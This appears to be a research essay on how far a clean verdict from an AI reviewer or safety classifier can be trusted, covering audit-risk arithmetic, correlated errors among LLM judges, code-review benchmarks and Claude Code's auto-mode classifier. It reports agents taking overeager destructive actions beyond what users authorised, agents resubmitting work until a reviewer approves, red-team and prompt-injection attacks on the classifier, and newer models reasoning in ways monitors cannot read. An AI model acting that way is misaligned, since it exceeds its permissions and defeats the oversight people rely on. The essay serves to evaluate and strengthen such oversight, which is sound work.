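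The two methods calculate different probabilities. In the 40% case, the reviewer wrongly clears 2,000 of 10,000 items. Dividing by all 10,000 gives 20%, the joint probability that an item is defective and gets a clean verdict. Dividing by the 7,700 cleared items gives 26%, the conditional probability that an item is defective given its clean verdict. A manager deciding whether to install the reviewer might want the joint probability, because it predicts how many defects the reviewer will miss. Someone holding a clean verdict needs the conditional probability, because they already know their item isn't among the 2,300 that the reviewer flagged.

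Accounting researchers noticed this problem long ago. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, argued that the conditional probability is the more appropriate measure, and that calculating it requires both of the auditor's error rates. The audit risk model leaves out false alarms. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, gave the example of an account with a 25% chance of a material error, internal controls that miss 30% of errors, and two audit procedures that miss 40% and 25%. Multiplying these gives a 0.75% joint risk that an error exists and goes undetected. The conditional risk, that an error exists given that the procedures found none, is 0.99% if the procedures never raise false alarms, and 1.16% if they raise them 5% and 10% of the time, respectively.

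Even these small differences can change how much work the auditor does. Kinney supposed that the auditor would accept a risk of 3%. In this example, the chance of an error and the chances that the controls and the first procedure miss it already multiply to 3%, so the joint formula requires no detailed testing, while the conditional formula still requires some. The gap also widens as errors become more common. If the initial chance of a material error were 75%, the joint risk would be 2.25% and the conditional risk about 9.5%.

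IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines audit risk as the risk of an inappropriate opinion "when the financial statements are materially misstated". Taken literally, this is the auditor's miss rate, a third quantity, which would be 50% in both examples. If an AI company reported a "5% risk of an incorrect approval", its customers wouldn't know which of the three quantities it meant.

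The audit risk model is still useful for planning because it ties the required quality of a review to the work under review. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* requires a lower detection risk when the risk of misstatement is higher. For an AI reviewer, we can solve the conditional formula for m. Suppose an organisation wants no more than 1% of cleared items to be defective, and the reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer may miss up to 8.6% of defects if 10% of incoming items are defective, but only 1.4% if 40% are.

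Kinney also doubted that anyone could estimate the factors separately. He imagined asking an airport security guard how many passengers would carry guns if there were no X-ray machine. The guard has never seen the airport without one, and passengers leave their guns at home because they expect to be scanned. Programmers may likewise check their work more carefully, or less, when they know an AI will review it. A base rate measured before a team adopted the reviewer may therefore be wrong afterwards.

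### How uncertain a measured miss rate is

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for its auto-mode classifier comes from 52 real cases, so the classifier missed 9 of them. Another 52 cases of the same kind would probably have produced a different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one.

For 9 misses in 52 cases, the 95% interval for the classifier's miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%, or from one dangerous action in twelve to nearly one in three. A test of 52 cases would produce nine or more misses only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 8.2%, and nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 30.3%. To know the rate to within about five percentage points, Anthropic would need around 220 cases, and it can collect a real case only when an agent attempts something dangerous and someone notices.

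This interval matters less than uncertainty about the base rate. If 10% of the actions reaching the classifier were dangerous, then with the measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, between 0.9% and 3.3% of the allowed actions would be dangerous, depending on where in the interval the true miss rate lay. If only one action in a thousand were dangerous, about 0.02% of the allowed actions would be dangerous at a 17% miss rate, about a hundredth of the share at a 10% base rate.

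The interval also covers only random sampling error. It can't account for a new type of task or an attacker who has studied the classifier.

### When a test finds no failures

A reviewer that misses nothing in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. By this "rule of three", after n cases with no misses, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

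Auditors have long used the same arithmetic. A US standard gave the example of sampling 60 transactions to be 95% confident that staff ignore a control no more than 5% of the time. Three divided by 60 is 5%, so the sample must contain no failures. Kinney explained that the example was meant to show auditors that a sample of 5 or 10 is far too small.

Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus 5.5's high-effort reviews, and none of the verdicts changed. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 15% on how often a verdict would change, and their own method gives 16%. Opus may be highly consistent, but 20 repeats can't rule out that its verdict would change on one patch in seven.

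Claims of extreme rarity need far more evidence. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a requirement that passenger aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement isn't excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

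It is hard to show that software meets the requirement. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we began with no opinion about its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing as t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To have an even chance of a billion more, we would first need to observe a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would reduce this to about 114 years.

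Strong prior evidence could shorten the test, but it would have to supply nearly all the confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours beforehand. They concluded that a good record with similar products doesn't justify such confidence, since nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two programs are. A mathematical proof avoids the statistics, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

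By the rule of three, a developer would need to test a classifier on three million dangerous commands without a single miss to claim that it misses fewer than one in a million. Developers can easily generate that many artificial commands, but Anthropic's classifier did much better on artificial cases than on real ones, so a perfect score on them might be weak evidence about real use. The developer would also need to run new tests after each update to the model, since Littlewood and Strigini point out that a change intended as a repair can introduce new faults.

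Cleared items can be very safe because dangerous ones are very rare to begin with. The review then contributes little to that safety, so claiming that cleared items are safe requires evidence that the base rate is low.

### What a second reviewer adds

An organisation that can't prove one reviewer is reliable might add a second. Suppose the first reviewer has 80% recall and checks work containing 100 defects, so it misses 20. If the second has the same recall and its misses are independent of the first's, it catches 16 of those 20 and leaves 4. If it misses exactly the same defects as the first, it catches none of the 20.

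If 10% of submissions have a defect, and a reviewer catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound submissions, one clean verdict leaves a 2.3% chance of a defect. Two clean verdicts from independent reviewers leave a 0.5% chance. If the reviewers share all their blind spots, a manager who assumes they are independent would understate the risk almost fivefold.

Separate development doesn't guarantee independence. Littlewood and Strigini discuss systems in which different teams write versions of the same program, so that one version can be right where another is wrong. Experiments found that these systems were more reliable than single versions, but much less reliable than they would be if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder, and every team's version tends to fail on them. Some defects are likewise harder to catch. Suppose every reviewer catches all of 75 easy defects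 and has a 20% chance of catching each of 25 hard ones, which gives each reviewer 80% recall on average. The 20 or so defects that survive the first review are all hard, so even a second reviewer that works separately will catch only about 4 and leave 16.

The number of missed defects also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. If any reviewer's objection stops the work, adding a second reviewer can reduce the number of missed defects but never increase it, though it also leads to more false alarms. If the majority decides, a reviewer that spots a real defect may be outvoted.

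### Evidence that language models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

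A model acting as a judge will mark another model's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure is

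similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for every judge after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a large Llama model from Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

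A study of 130 models found that their errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Those models are now old, and the study can't establish what caused the trend. If the trend has continued, today's reviewers are individually better, but adding a second reviewer helps less than it used to.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes in a panel of k judges, whose errors have an average correlation φ, is

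k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. If two code reviewers with 80% recall had errors correlated to the same degree, together they would miss about 10 of 100 defects, compared with 4 if their errors were independent and 20 if they both missed the same defects.

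Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it appears. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. People disagreed about some of the ambiguous sentences, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result in a field with firmer answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

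Those studies used questions with fixed answers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) instead tested reviewers on code and documents containing 150 planted errors, all produced by Claude Opus 4.6. In a fresh session, Opus found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. Two separate Opus reviews together missed 86, so using a different model for the second review helped. But if the two models' misses had been independent, they would have missed only about 54.

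Some of that benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Song also used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and did not check the results by hand.

Shared blind spots matter most when the reviewer needs knowledge that the code doesn't contain. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code from its own model family and caught all five ordinary bugs on every run. The researchers then tested four models from three families on five bugs that could be recognised only with outside knowledge of the subject, and gave them no specification. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. A written specification might have helped more than another reviewer.

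New evidence can help more than a new model in other settings too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%. For code, this might mean having one reviewer read the change while another runs it and checks the results.

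### Models reviewing their own work

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists several studies that found it. An AI reviewer with this tendency would have a higher miss rate on its own work than on work by others.

Whether a model reviews its work in the same conversation seems to matter more than whether it is told the work is its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models more often failed to report risky actions and incorrect code when they judged their own output later in the same conversation than when they were given that output to assess in a new one. Telling a model that it had produced the work did not by itself make it lenient. A developer who estimates m from a fixed set of examples will therefore underestimate it for a reviewer that checks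 its own actions within a conversation.

A fresh conversation removes this source of leniency, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. How much a self-review adds also depends on how thoroughly the model checked its work the first time. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own drafts helped Codex with GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. Opus spent more than twice as long on each task, so it had probably already found most of the errors it could find.

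### Revising until the reviewer stops objecting

AI agents often revise their work until a reviewer has no more complaints. This improves the work, but it changes what can be inferred from the final verdict. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 items are defective and the reviewer flags 50 of those 100. The agent repairs all 50 perfectly and resubmits them. All 1,000 items now have a clean verdict, including the 50 whose defects the reviewer missed. The defect rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, but further rounds with the same reviewer can't reduce it if the reviewer keeps missing the same defects.

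Repairs may also go wrong. If one in five hides a defect from the reviewer without removing it, 60 defective items remain, and the agent has no reason to look for them because it has met its target. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of agents that edit code for drawing diagrams, found that revision still works with an imperfect checker, as long as the checker rarely accepts work too early. A mistaken acceptance is especially harmful because it ends the revisions.

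Easy defects tend to disappear first, so later rounds achieve less. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers fixed each fault as it caused a failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A long series of fixes is therefore poor evidence that few defects remain.

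A reviewer that may give different verdicts on the same code creates another risk. Suppose it has an 80% chance of flagging a particular bug each time it reads the code, independently of earlier readings. If the code is read five times and any objection blocks it, the bug has about a 0.03% chance of getting through. If the agent can instead submit the same code up to five times and stop at the first approval, the chance rises to 67%. Anyone relying on the final approval needs to know how many attempts came before it and whether the agent changed the code between them.

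## How often AI reviewers miss defects

Measured miss rates for AI reviewers range from a few per cent to more than 90%, depending on the task, the reviewer and how the testers chose the defects. A clean verdict is most trustworthy when a program can check every step of the work and least trustworthy when experts disagree about the right answer.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core, the kernel, verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Unless the kernel has a fault, it rejects any proof with a gap, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so its miss rate for invalid proofs is effectively zero. Authors can add unproved assumptions, but Lean will list everything a theorem assumes.

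A pass establishes that the formal statement follows from those assumptions, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers. An author who forgets this may prove a theorem about the wrong quantity.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a programmer wants a sorting function that is proved correct, but requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

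A reader who trusts Lean can skip a thousand-page proof but still has to read the statement being proved and its definitions. Most work that AI reviewers examine has no such formal statement. Nobody has defined in formal logic which commands a user would have wanted, or what makes a summary of a safety investigation fair. For these tasks, developers have to estimate the reviewer's miss rate by experiment.

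### The two stages of auto mode

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode decides whether to block an action in two stages, which use the same model and nearly the same prompt. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the model allows it. Otherwise, the model reasons through the case in the second stage and makes the final decision. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

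| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use. In a session of 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 17, while the full classifier would block about one. But the second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't reduce the number of misses and usually adds to them. The first stage had flagged about three fifths of the missed overeager actions, and the second stage then released them.

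An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good. An "allow" is therefore least reliable when a vague request might or might not cover a destructive step. Independent researchers who tested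 auto mode on tasks with deliberately ambiguous permissions found a higher miss rate than Anthropic did.

The 17% may also be too low because of how Anthropic collected the 52 cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may be the hardest for a classifier to detect too.

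### Testing people and the classifier on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with the human check it would replace. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment where Claude Code asked for their permission as it worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

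Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused.

The classifier missed 116 commands. The testers caught 6 of those, so adding a person as a second reviewer would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to spot too.

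We can also estimate how much an approval lowered the odds that a command was dangerous. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate, a tester's approval multiplied those odds by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89, which is hardly better than no review. With the 0.4% false-alarm rate from the earlier test, the classifier's approval multiplied them by about 0.11.

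People did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but some of the decline could come from differences between testers, since those who approve everything quickly may get through more requests.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. They also knew less about the systems than an engineer who works with them every day. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't measure how the testers or the classifier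 handle cases where consent is unclear, which caused most of the classifier's earlier misses.

### Evidence from real use and from attackers

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

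This comparison involves people's own projects, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, 10,000 manual sessions would include about 6.3 with serious unrequested harm and 10,000 auto-mode sessions about 7.2, which would reverse the result. The users who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work. A model graded the sessions, so the result also depends on that AI reviewer's miss rate.

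One of Anthropic's customer reports is even weaker evidence. At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic describes as evidence that "it's doing real work". With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would block something in about 10% of sessions even if each session contained only 26 actions, all of them harmless.

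In a harsher test, the evaluator Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the attacks the classifier missed with Anthropic, whose engineers strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

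The most impressive result is the weakest evidence about the classifier. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even with every permission check switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. The models nearly always ignored the hostile instructions on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch.

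Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves, even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if the reviewer is an engineer who knows the system, reads each command and expects that something may be wrong. The testers in the study reviewed commands differently. People do seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although many of those rejections are probably because users prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger.

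None of these tests measured how many dangerous commands a careful expert catches. They support replacing a reflexive click with the classifier, but they don't show whether a company should use the classifier instead of its best engineer to review a database migration.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues gave up some of the Codex reviewer's recall so that programmers would not bypass it as too noisy. They could choose the balance between precision and recall because instructions alone can shift it. Telling the model to report only the most critical and certain problems raises precision and lowers recall, while telling it to share as many findings as possible does the opposite. The model behind the Codex reviewer therefore has no single miss rate, and the strength of a clean verdict depends on the instructions each team gives it.

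By contrast, when OpenAI trains models to write code, its automated checks look for as many mistakes as possible and may raise many false alarms, since no programmer has to read them. An organisation that uses clean verdicts to decide which changes can skip human review has more in common with this training setup. It could run the reviewer on a high-recall setting and send everything flagged to a person. People would have to review more changes, but a clean verdict would be stronger evidence that a change has no defects.

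A reviewer's recall also depends on what it can see. Many earlier systems received only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. When the OpenAI team gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training for code review improved the results again.

The team measured recall on problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They gave a newer version varying amounts of computation to find them again. Even with little computation, it found a substantial share. But it consistently found more of the known problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as computation was reduced. This is worrying because the tool's main purpose is to keep up with AI-written code.

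The test probably overstates recall for both kinds of code. An AI reviewer had already found every problem in it, so a bug that both versions overlook can't lower the score. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the opposite limitation too, that the test can't credit the newer reviewer for finding a real problem nobody had identified before.

Most figures from everyday use describe the reviewer's comments and don't measure how many bugs it missed. OpenAI runs the reviewer on every pull request in its internal repositories, and authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. The figure is 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on those written by people. Over 80% of users' reactions to comments are positive.

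Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix, but they give no figure, and better code-writing models could also be the reason.

These percentages also don't show how hard the comments are to judge. Trębacz said in a talk about the system that several times a comment on her own code looked wrong, and she realised Codex was right only after an hour of close study. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade comments on code they hadn't written, and they presumably made some of the same mistakes.

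The same talk shows why the team warned against treating a clean review as a guarantee. OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer to verify their code, assuming that a thumbs-up meant it was safe to deploy. The team tracks how many problems still get through and said these problems were not yet prominent.

### Code-review benchmarks

Outside researchers have measured recall directly by giving AI reviewers old pull requests with bugs that people later confirmed. One of the largest tests is CRBugBench, from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which has 1,800 review tasks in five programming languages from 98 open-source projects and two large industrial ones. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered after the merge.

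The second figure is more useful for deciding whether AI can replace a human reviewer, because the people who first reviewed the code missed all of those bugs. A miss rate of 36% on them is therefore still an achievement.

Both figures probably overstate the performance of a reviewer told not to comment when in doubt. In CRBugBench, the reviewer ranks its findings by severity and gets credit if the known bug is among the top five. A reviewer that always lists five possible problems could score very well without ever giving a clean verdict. Codex's reviewer, which makes no comment on most Codex-written pull requests, would need a stricter test.

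The researchers also found cases in which a reviewer accepted a misleading description of the pull request. Anthropic tries to prevent the same failure in auto mode by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier. When its engineers tried including those explanations and the results of the agent's tools, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions. A code reviewer can't ignore the description as easily, because it is often the only statement of what the change is meant to do.

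Detection rates were much lower on a second benchmark. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 584 known defects in open-source software back to the pull requests that introduced them. It tested eight review agents, using four underlying models, and the best found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%.

The example in the previous section used a base rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, a clean verdict from a reviewer that finds a third of defects would leave a 7.3% chance of a defect. If the reviewer found only 8.1% of defects, the chance would be 9.7%, almost the same as without a review.

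The benchmarks could both be right despite the gap between a third and 64%, because they use different projects, models and rules for deciding whether a comment has identified the known bug. In CR-Bench-v2, three language models make that decision. A buyer who reads that an AI reviewer "catches 80% of bugs" should ask who originally found the bugs and when, and how many comments the reviewer was allowed.

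An average can also hide large differences between types of bug. In *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the same benchmark, four agents did well on structural faults and on faults in how parts of a system connect, but none found any memory faults. Programmers usually discover memory faults by running the program, so reading the code may never be enough to find them. All four agents did find a larger share of the severe defects than of the minor ones. If this holds elsewhere, the defects that reviewers miss will do less harm than one would expect from their number.

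### Judging research proposals

A bug eventually makes a program fail, which settles whether the reviewer should have caught it, but a weak research proposal may never fail so clearly. The researchers might get a dull or misleading result and never learn what a better proposal would have achieved.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

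Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The estimate is for researchers who had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, an advantage the models didn't have. Before any discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. A single researcher reading quickly might therefore be little better than a model at this task. For most pairs of proposals, there may be no settled answer.

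The models that scored near chance included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. Still, these results give no sign that skill at other tasks carries over to this kind of judgement.

Models do some parts of research well. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development and had them design a series of experiments, while a separate coding agent ran each one and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. A model with a poor idea soon saw a poor result and could try something else. A reviewer approving a proposal has no results to learn from, so its judgement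 has to be good before anyone runs the experiment.

When an AI company asks a model whether its safety research plan is sound, the situation is much closer to the one in TASTE. On current evidence, the model's approval should hardly change anyone's opinion of the plan. Checking the plan's arithmetic or finding a missing control group is a different and probably easier task, but TASTE doesn't measure how well models do it.

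### Applying these results to other work

A proof checker's guarantee carries over to any subject where someone can write the right formal statement, because it depends on rules rather than a sample of past cases. The other results are averages over particular cases, so they carry over less well to other subjects.

Even small changes in the task can greatly change the miss rate. Within CRBugBench, the best reviewer's miss rate rose from about 20% to 36% for bugs that people had at first overlooked. Auto mode missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the study of testers but 17% of the real overeager actions in the earlier test. The difference between auto mode's two results may partly reflect chance or changes in the classifier between the tests, which is another reason not to apply the 11% figure to ambiguous requests.

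Reviewing a contract, a medical record or a safety report is very different from any of these tasks. A company that wants to use AI reviewers for such documents would do better to plant known errors in a few hundred of its own and count how many the reviewer misses than to rely on a miss rate from code review. Planted errors are usually easier to find than natural ones, so the measured miss rate would be too low, but it would come from the right kind of document.

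A miss rate can also go out of date when the model under review changes, even if the reviewer stays the same. Many monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that caught most bad intentions in an older model's reasoning might miss them in a newer model that no longer writes them down.

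Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors has become more urgent.

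## How readers understand assurance reports

A verdict can be accurate and still mislead readers who think it means more than it does. Auditors have had this problem for decades. An auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts, investors take it as a sign that the company is healthy, and they blame the auditor when the company collapses. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an assurance report means and what it actually means.

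Quick (2020), in *The audit expectation gap*, counted 88 articles on the subject among survey studies alone. For AI reviewers, the most useful studies are experiments in which people read the same information with different assurance reports, because these measure how much the wording affects readers' confidence.

### The expectation gap and its parts

In 1974, Liggio defined the expectation gap as the difference between how users of financial statements expect auditors to perform and how auditors expect themselves to perform. This definition doesn't distinguish reasonable expectations, such as that an auditor will notice when half of a company's inventory is missing, from unreasonable ones, such as that an auditor will guarantee the company's survival.

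Lee and Ali explain in *The 'Knowledge Gap' and 'Deficient Performance Gap' between Auditors and Corporate Managers* that in 1978 the Cohen Commission, which the US accounting profession set up to examine auditors' responsibilities, compared what the public expects or needs with what auditors can reasonably expect to accomplish. A FutureLearn course points out that both definitions overlook the possibility that auditors may fail to do something everyone agrees they should.

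In *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society*, Porter (1990) allowed for all of these cases. She counted an expectation as reasonable if it fitted the auditor's role and was worth the cost of meeting. She divided the gap into three parts and proposed a remedy for each. The last column of the table below applies her scheme to AI code review.

| Part of the gap | Meaning | Porter's remedy | Example with an AI code reviewer |
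|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable expectations | The public expects more than auditors can reasonably do | Education and better communication | A manager takes "no comments" to mean that the code has no bugs |
| Deficient standards | The public reasonably expects something that the standards don't require | Wider standards | Nobody has instructed the reviewer to look for exposed passwords |
| Deficient performance | Auditors fall short of the existing standards | Stricter enforcement | The reviewer misses a bug of a kind it is supposed to catch |

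Porter asked people in New Zealand about 30 possible duties of an auditor. In her results, published in 1993, deficient standards accounted for 50% of the audit expectation gap, unreasonable expectations for 34% and deficient performance for 16%. A 2017 survey in Libya produced almost the same division. But a later comparison found that unreasonable expectations were the main component in the UK, while deficient standards remained the main one in New Zealand.

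These figures rest on opinion. Porter's "deficient performance" is performance that respondents believed to be poor, since outsiders rarely see an audit being done.

If Porter's proportions held for AI reviewers, better explanations could close only about a third of the gap. A developer who answers every complaint about a missed bug by pointing to a disclaimer treats them all as unreasonable expectations. Quick calls the corresponding strategy in auditing, teaching the public what auditors already do, "defensive", and calls changing what auditors do "constructive".

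Surveys most often find a gap over fraud, and auditors have responded to it in both ways. The profession spent much of the twentieth century moving away from looking for fraud. After repeated scandals, regulators gradually made auditors responsible for it again, and auditors must now obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement due to fraud. Part of what the public wanted had therefore been achievable all along. But no standard can provide absolute assurance, and many investors wanted it. In a 1994 survey of US investors, 71% wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material misstatement due to fraud, and 47% wanted the same for honest errors.

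### Whether readers can tell limited from reasonable assurance

Most large US companies that pay for assurance on their sustainability reports buy the cheaper, limited kind. Fewer than 10% of those that publish such reports obtain reasonable assurance. If investors can't tell limited from reasonable assurance, or think they are nearly equivalent, they will trust most of these reports too much.

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, tested this in a 2×2×2 experiment with 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Everyone read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had beaten its target for reducing water use. Half saw an auditor's report giving limited assurance on the figures, and the other half saw one giving reasonable assurance. The researchers also varied whether the company had written its sustainability report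 for investors alone or for a wider public, but this made no significant difference to confidence.

Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, how sure they were that the water figures were fairly stated, accurate and complete. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| | Auditors | MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | 7.52 | 7.38 |
| Limited assurance | 5.80 | 6.49 |
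| Difference | 1.72 | 0.89 |

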